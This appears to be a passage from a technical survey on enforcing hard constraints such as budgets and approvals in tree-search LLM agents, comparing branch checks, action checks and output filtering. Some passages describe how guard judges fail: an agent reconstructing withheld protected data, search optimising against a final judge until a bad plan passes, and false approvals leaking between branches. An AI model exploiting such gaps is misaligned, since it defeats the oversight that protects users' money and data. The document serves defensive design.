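A language model proposes only a few actions at a time, so if none of them is allowed, it may have overlooked a good one. The search can first ask for new proposals and state which rule the old ones broke. If the new ones fail too, it can close the node and return to an earlier one. Once the root has no allowed action left, the agent should stop and tell the traveller what it found, for example that the cheapest trip costs 1,080 dollars. It can then ask for a higher cap or a different date. Ying and colleagues count both reporting a block and asking the operator as safe ways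 to end a run.

If the traveller does not reply to the question before the fare expires, the agent should take the safe default and not book, because the traveller has not approved the purchase.

### Information from abandoned branches

Suppose the travel agent's search simulates asking for approval, and the language model predicts that the traveller will say yes. The search later abandons that branch but saves a note that the traveller accepts non-refundable fares. If the agent reads that note in another branch, it may buy the ticket without having asked the traveller. Code that looks for an approval in the agent's notes would let the purchase through.

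*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that separates branches, in which one language model alternates between two roles. In the Execution role, the model works on a single branch and receives only the history from the root to its current node. In the Reflection role, it receives a short summary of every node, chooses where to continue and writes an instruction for the next piece of work. The software then restores the chosen path and its saved files.

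This separation keeps the full history of an abandoned branch away from the model that carries out the work, but Reflection reads the summaries of all branches, so it could copy the false approval into its next instruction. Li and colleagues built the separation to keep contexts short and focused. They report task success and resource use, but not how much information passes between branches.

Complete separation would also discard useful lessons. Planarian leaves the agent's memory intact after a rollback so that the agent can avoid repeating a failed attempt. In the video game *Mario*, an agent that could return to saved states scored 15 times as much as one that could not. Guo and colleagues recognize that old records may mislead the agent by describing effects that no longer exist, so Planarian adds a notice after each rollback that describes the restored state and what happened in earlier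 attempts.

To enforce a hard constraint, the software can share lessons between branches but store the facts that decide permission separately. A note that one airline charges for baggage may help every branch. An approval, however, should count only if the booking system received it in a real message from the traveller for that particular fare. A summary, reflection or simulated reply should never count as approval.

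### Budgets that start again

An agent can exceed its budget for a trip even if each search tracks the remaining budget correctly. For example, the agent may crash after a payment and start a new session with a fresh cap. Across $m$ sessions that each enforce the cap $d$, total spending can reach $m\times d$.

Direct evidence of how often this happens is lacking, but the design of existing systems shows how it could. Dong and colleagues write that a restored agent in DeltaBox continues from the saved point "entirely unaware of the rollback". If the agent keeps its spending total in its own memory or in a file that DeltaBox restores, the total returns to its old value, but the real payment is not reversed. WebOperator starts a new tree after a destructive action, which would create a similar problem for a planner that, like C-MCTS, counts costs only from the root.

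The remedy is to keep one ledger for the whole trip instead of a separate one for each session. Only the payment software should be able to write to it, and neither the agent nor its rollback system should be able to restore it to an earlier state. A ledger in a database that the agent reaches through Planarian would not work, because a rollback could delete the record of a payment made through another channel.

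That software also has to handle two sessions that run at once. If both read a remaining budget of 600 dollars and each then spends 500, they exceed the budget together. To prevent this, the software can reserve the highest possible price before it attempts a payment. With $P$ dollars already paid and $R$ dollars reserved, the remaining budget is

$$B=d-P-R.$$

If the cap is 1,000 dollars, with 400 already paid and 250 reserved, any session can commit at most 350 more. The software must check the balance and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that no other session can use the same money. It releases a reservation only after confirming that the payment failed. If the connection drops before the airline replies, the money stays reserved until someone finds out whether the purchase went through.

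## Enforcement during search compared with filtering outputs

Payment software that checks the ledger stops an overspend at the last possible moment, but a system can also apply the constraint earlier, while the agent is still planning. A *branch check* tests each possible step before the search adds it to the tree. *Output filtering* rejects a finished plan if it breaks the constraint. An *action check* tests each real action just before the agent takes it.

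Suppose the travel agent needs a flight and a hotel for at most 1,000 dollars. A branch check removes a 700-dollar flight from any branch that already contains a 400-dollar hotel. Output filtering lets the search finish planning the 1,100-dollar trip, then rejects it for exceeding the cap. An action check runs when the agent is about to pay, so it can catch a fare that has risen since the plan passed. But it is a poor planning tool, because if the agent has already paid 700 dollars for the flight, blocking the hotel keeps spending under the cap but leaves the traveller without a room.

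### The cost of rejecting late

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each step is acceptable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A complete plan then passes with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. Output filtering has to generate about eight plans for each one that passes, which takes

$$\frac{20}{0.9^{20}}\approx 164$$

steps. A branch check that detects each bad step immediately and replaces it needs only $20/0.9\approx 22$.

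Part of this saving comes from stopping early. A system that abandons a plan at its first bad step and restarts from the beginning needs about 72 steps. The rest of the saving, about 50 steps, comes from keeping the good steps instead of restarting.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that steps pass or fail independently. Suppose instead that the model either interprets the rule correctly throughout a run, with probability 0.9, or misinterprets it throughout. Each step is still acceptable 90 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of complete plans pass, so output filtering also needs about 22 steps. A branch check that keeps resampling rejected steps would never get past the first step in the other 10 per cent of runs.

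Immediate detection matters just as much, because if a violation becomes visible only at the final step, a branch check accepts every earlier step and saves almost no computation. A ban on unapproved tickets is easy to check at every step, but it is much harder to tell from half a plan whether the whole trip will suit a traveller with a bad back.

The count of 164 against 22 also leaves out the compute used for checking. Output filtering checks about eight finished plans, while the branch check makes about 22 checks. If every check uses the same compute regardless of text length, filtering uses less in total once one check takes more compute than about ten generated steps. Code that compares a price with a balance uses almost no compute, but a learned judge can be slow. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that a safety check by AGrail, a guard that is itself an agent, takes about eight times as long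 as one by a guard model. Repeated scoring is also why Qiu and colleagues found ordinary tree search less efficient than best-of-N sampling as a defence against jailbreaks.

Filtering can also take less elapsed time, because a system can generate separate plans in parallel. But the number of plans it must generate before one passes is unpredictable, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this number has no upper limit. In the 20-step example, there is a 7 per cent chance that the first 20 plans all fail.

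### How the check changes the answer

Even with unlimited computation, the two approaches can return different plans. Suppose the model begins with one of two openings, each half the time. Only 10 per cent of the ways it completes opening A are acceptable, compared with 90 per cent for opening B. Output filtering returns opening A with probability

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.9}=0.1$$

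and opening B with probability 0.9. Now suppose that a system blocks only unacceptable final steps and lets the model choose among the rest. Every run then ends acceptably, but the choice of opening has already happened, so each opening still appears half the time.

Researchers know this effect from grammar-constrained decoding, which makes a language model write text in a fixed format, such as a valid database query. The usual method, masking, blocks forbidden tokens, as in the household planner by Albinhassan and colleagues. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. A string is valid if it is 00000 or starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, filtering returns 00000 one time in 17. Masking returns it half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the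 time and every later digit must then be 0.

To match the filter's results, a system has to weight each next token $x$ by the chance of a valid ending:

$$P(x\mid \text{text so far, valid})\ \propto\ P(x\mid \text{text so far})\times P(\text{valid}\mid \text{text so far},x).$$

The last factor is a prediction, much like the one a safety critic makes for a branch. Computing it exactly is impractical, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from the state of the program that checks the grammar. By a standard measure of divergence, the resulting distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than the one masking produces, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

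The distortion from masking can lower quality. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on writing database queries for 1,034 questions. With masking, 52.5 per cent of the queries returned the right result. Filtering raised this to 57.6 per cent but needed 2.06 samples per question instead of one.

CARS is a filter that records, after each text it generates, which beginnings can never lead to a valid result and excludes them from later samples. It reached 57.8 per cent with 1.11 samples per question and keeps the same output distribution as plain filtering. In a test that required valid XML files, CARS produced 100 of them in 440 attempts, while plain filtering had not reached 100 after 2,000. CARS helps least when violations appear late in a text, because each rejected text then rules out only a tiny share of the possibilities.

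*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) compared the approaches on five tasks. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 1, and the seconds per example. The token-checking method generated one output, filtering started from ten complete outputs, and the corrected method developed five outputs together.

| Task | Token checks | Filtering | Token checks with correction |
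|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.57 / 1.1 | 0.60 / 2.8 | 0.61 / 5.3 |
| Structured documents (JSON) | 0.78 / 3.8 | 0.85 / 6.2 | 0.90 / 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 0.18 / 0.8 | 0.21 / 4.6 | 0.53 / 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.57 / 0.6 | 0.54 / 2.0 | 0.57 / 1.5 |
| Text patterns | 0.99 / 0.1 | 0.78 / 0.3 | 0.99 / 0.4 |

The 95 per cent intervals for token checks and filtering overlap in every row except the last, where token checks are clearly better. For molecules and text patterns, the token check accepts a partial text only if some valid ending exists, so the model cannot reach a dead end. The other three checks are looser. The correction made the largest difference on planning goals, where the unaided model scored only 0.03.

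The corrected method tracks how much probability the model assigns to allowed tokens. When that probability is very low, the text is probably near a dead end, and the method tends to drop it and copy a more promising text. A tree search could use a similar signal. If most of the flights that the travel agent proposes on a branch are over budget, the branch should get fewer simulations, even though no step has exceeded the cap yet.

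The filter's mix of openings is not always the right one for planning. If the few acceptable plans after opening A are excellent, a search for the best plan should find them. Opening B is safer in another way, because it leaves more room to recover if something goes wrong.

The source of the failures also matters. In these tests, whether an output passes depends on the model's choices, but on an airline's site it also depends on chance. Suppose a plan exceeds the budget in one simulated run out of ten because the fare rises. A filter that checks single runs will keep one of the nine that stayed within budget, but the real trip still has a 10 per cent chance of going over. The filter has to evaluate the plan across its possible outcomes.

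### A direct test in a board game

Alrashedy and colleagues compared checking constraints during search with filtering outputs on 100 examples from the board game Risk. GPT-4.1 generated the same number of candidates for both methods. The score is the distance between the planned troop placement and a person's. Checking during search scored 0.75 and took 9.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.86 and 13.6 seconds for filtering. The researchers say filtering often failed because a plan broke a constraint early and the search then wasted effort on the rest, but they give no failure rate.

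The result fits the efficiency argument, but it is weak evidence about hard constraints. The distance does not measure how often either method broke a rule. The comparison has no margin of error and covers one model and one stage of one game. The better method also checked the final plan, so the test compares filtering alone with filtering plus branch checks.

Other results in the same paper make the size of the benefit uncertain. In its main experiment, the same method and model had a distance of 0.51, which suggests that the 100 examples were harder or that the search was smaller. On another 200 examples, removing the constraints but keeping the plain-language intentions raised the distance only from 0.51 to 0.52, while removing both raised it to 0.79. The intentions alone may therefore have guided the model almost as well as the coded constraints did.

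Troop placement also lacks most of the travel agent's difficulties. There are no prices that can change between the plan and the action, and a misplaced troop costs no money. The experiment cannot show whether branch checks would keep their advantage with a learned judge, which is slower than code and sometimes wrong.

Tree search also needs useful scores to justify its computation. *Spend Less, Reason Better* found that arranging an agent's reasoning in a tree without scoring the steps made its answers worse, because the search spread a limited budget over poor paths. Scoring each step improved the answers substantially. A system that scores finished plans well but partial plans poorly may do better with filtering.

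### Comparisons on agent tasks

Most studies of agents compare action checks with weaker safeguards and do not use tree search. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks rules about the order of tool calls, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. If a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another one. With open models, it can go back and replace a single argument. Closed models do not expose all their token probabilities, so Agent-C rejects the whole call and samples again, which amounts to filtering outputs one action at a time.

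Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. Open models without safeguards followed the rules in 38 per cent of cases on average. AgentSpec, another system that monitors actions, raised this to 82 per cent, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, to 74 per cent. Agent-C reached 100 per cent, which is expected because its code blocks every call that breaks a written rule.

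The effect on useful work is more informative because it shows that the early safeguard made the agent try a permitted call instead of simply stopping it. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent with GPT-5.

Results from programming are similar. *ContextCov* (2026) turns the written instructions in a software project into checks that run while a coding agent works. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with these checks, compared with 67.0 per cent for the plain agent and 50.3 per cent for an agent that revised its work using a language model's criticism. However, for the other two agents, the experiment used the checks only to score finished work. It did not test a filter that used the same checks to reject bad results and trigger new attempts, so the gap does not measure the difference between early checks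 and filtering.

Early checks help only with the rules that someone has encoded. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a planner with some travel rules built into its program. On 1,000 trip-planning tasks, it never sent a traveller to the same restaurant twice, because the program removed each restaurant from the list after using it. ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, made this mistake 156 times, and a planner called ATLAS made it 20 times. But the coded planner broke the user's explicit requirements 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS.

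Action checks can also make an agent less useful. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a layer between an agent and its tools that blocks forbidden actions and removes protected data before the agent can read it. They counted a trial as a serious failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. Across tests with four models on simulated business software, the layer cut serious failures from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent of trials, but the share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. However, when they counted only work that was both useful and safe, the layer raised completion by about 22 percentage points. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which sells software of this kind.

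Four final answers in those tests still contained a protected value that the layer had kept from the agent, because the agent had reconstructed it from other information. An action check cannot catch this, since no single tool call was at fault, but a check on the final answer could.

### What output filtering does well

A filter needs only a finished output and a way to check it, so it works with any closed model, and a developer can add it without changing the search. It can also check properties that depend on more than one step, such as whether a traveller lands before a meeting, whether the hotel dates match the flights, or whether five small purchases together break a rule.

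*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) makes a practical case for checking once, just before the agent's final reply. A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and running a judge model on each one adds delay. Agent frameworks also differ in where developers can insert a check, but the common ones allow it before the reply. At that point the judge can read the whole run, including risks that built up over several steps.

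The guard, a 4-billion-parameter model, reduced unsafe replies on three sets of tests: from 9 to 3 out of 16, from 109 to 70 out of 260, and from 33 to 15 out of 35. These tests include only harm that the reply itself would cause, such as revealing a hidden prompt. The researchers kept only 35 cases in the third set because many of the original attacks did their damage before the reply. Blocking the message "your flight is booked" does not cancel the flight, so for irreversible actions a filter has to examine the plan before the agent carries it out.

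A judge that is good at one kind of check may be poor at another. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on completed runs and on single actions that an agent was about to take. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Guard | Completed runs | Proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
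| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |

The two columns use different test sets, so part of each gap may come from the data. Even so, the guards rank differently in each column, and a developer who picked AgentDoG for its results on completed runs would get a guard that performs poorly at checking single actions. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on both kinds of input. When used to check actions on two sets of attacks, it cut the attack success rate by 77 per cent and lowered ordinary task completion by 2.8 percentage points.

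### Combining the checks

The checks suit different kinds of rule, so a system can use all of them. During the search, code should remove steps that certainly break a rule, such as a purchase that exceeds the remaining budget. It is safer to let a learned judge lower a branch's priority than delete the branch, since pruning on its scores may remove good plans. Once the search has a complete plan, a filter can examine the trip as a whole. Before each payment, code should check the current price, the ledger and the traveller's approval.

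People can review the coded rules in advance. For customer-service tasks, *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers 43 tools with 45 rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A language model drafts the rules from the written policy, and people correct them before the agent starts. The paper's experiments score compliance separately from task completion, so an agent that does nothing does not look successful.

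When a check rejects an action, the agent needs a way to continue. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that intercepts any call that would change data and, if it blocks the call, gives the agent instructions for correcting the problem. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most enforcement systems only block the action, record it or end the task. Agent-C can replace one bad call, but none of the systems in the survey rewrites the rest of the plan so that it satisfies every rule and still reaches the goal.

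A search tree could help here because it already contains alternatives. If the fare rises above the cap at payment, the agent can return to the tree and look for another flight. It first has to update the tree with what has actually happened, including the money already spent and any seats no longer available.

How much a final judge adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the search's evaluator. For a plan that breaks the rule,

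$$P(\text{both approve})=P(\text{evaluator approves})\times P(\text{judge approves}\mid\text{evaluator approved}).$$

Suppose the evaluator approves 5 per cent of such plans and the final judge approves 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both approve only 0.5 per cent. If the final check instead reruns the evaluator on the same text and gets the same score, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Rerunning the evaluator may still catch something new if it has better information, such as current prices or the whole itinerary instead of one step.

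When the evaluator that guides the search is also the final judge, it looks more accurate than it is, because the search favours plans that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. In *ContextCov*, work that an agent had revised in response to a language model critic satisfied that critic more often than any other method's work, but solved the fewest programming tasks. A developer should therefore measure the final judge's accuracy on plans that the search has selected, because its accuracy on ordinary plans may be much higher.

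A different model with different instructions is more likely to make different mistakes, though two models trained on similar data can still make some of the same ones. For spending limits, a program that adds up prices from the airline's records is even better.

If the search can try another plan after each rejection, it in effect optimizes against the final judge too, even if that judge was independent at first. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 10 per cent of plans that break the rule, and its errors are independent from one plan to the next. After 20 such plans, the chance that at least one has passed is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. With a limit of three plans per request, the chance is at most about 27 per cent.
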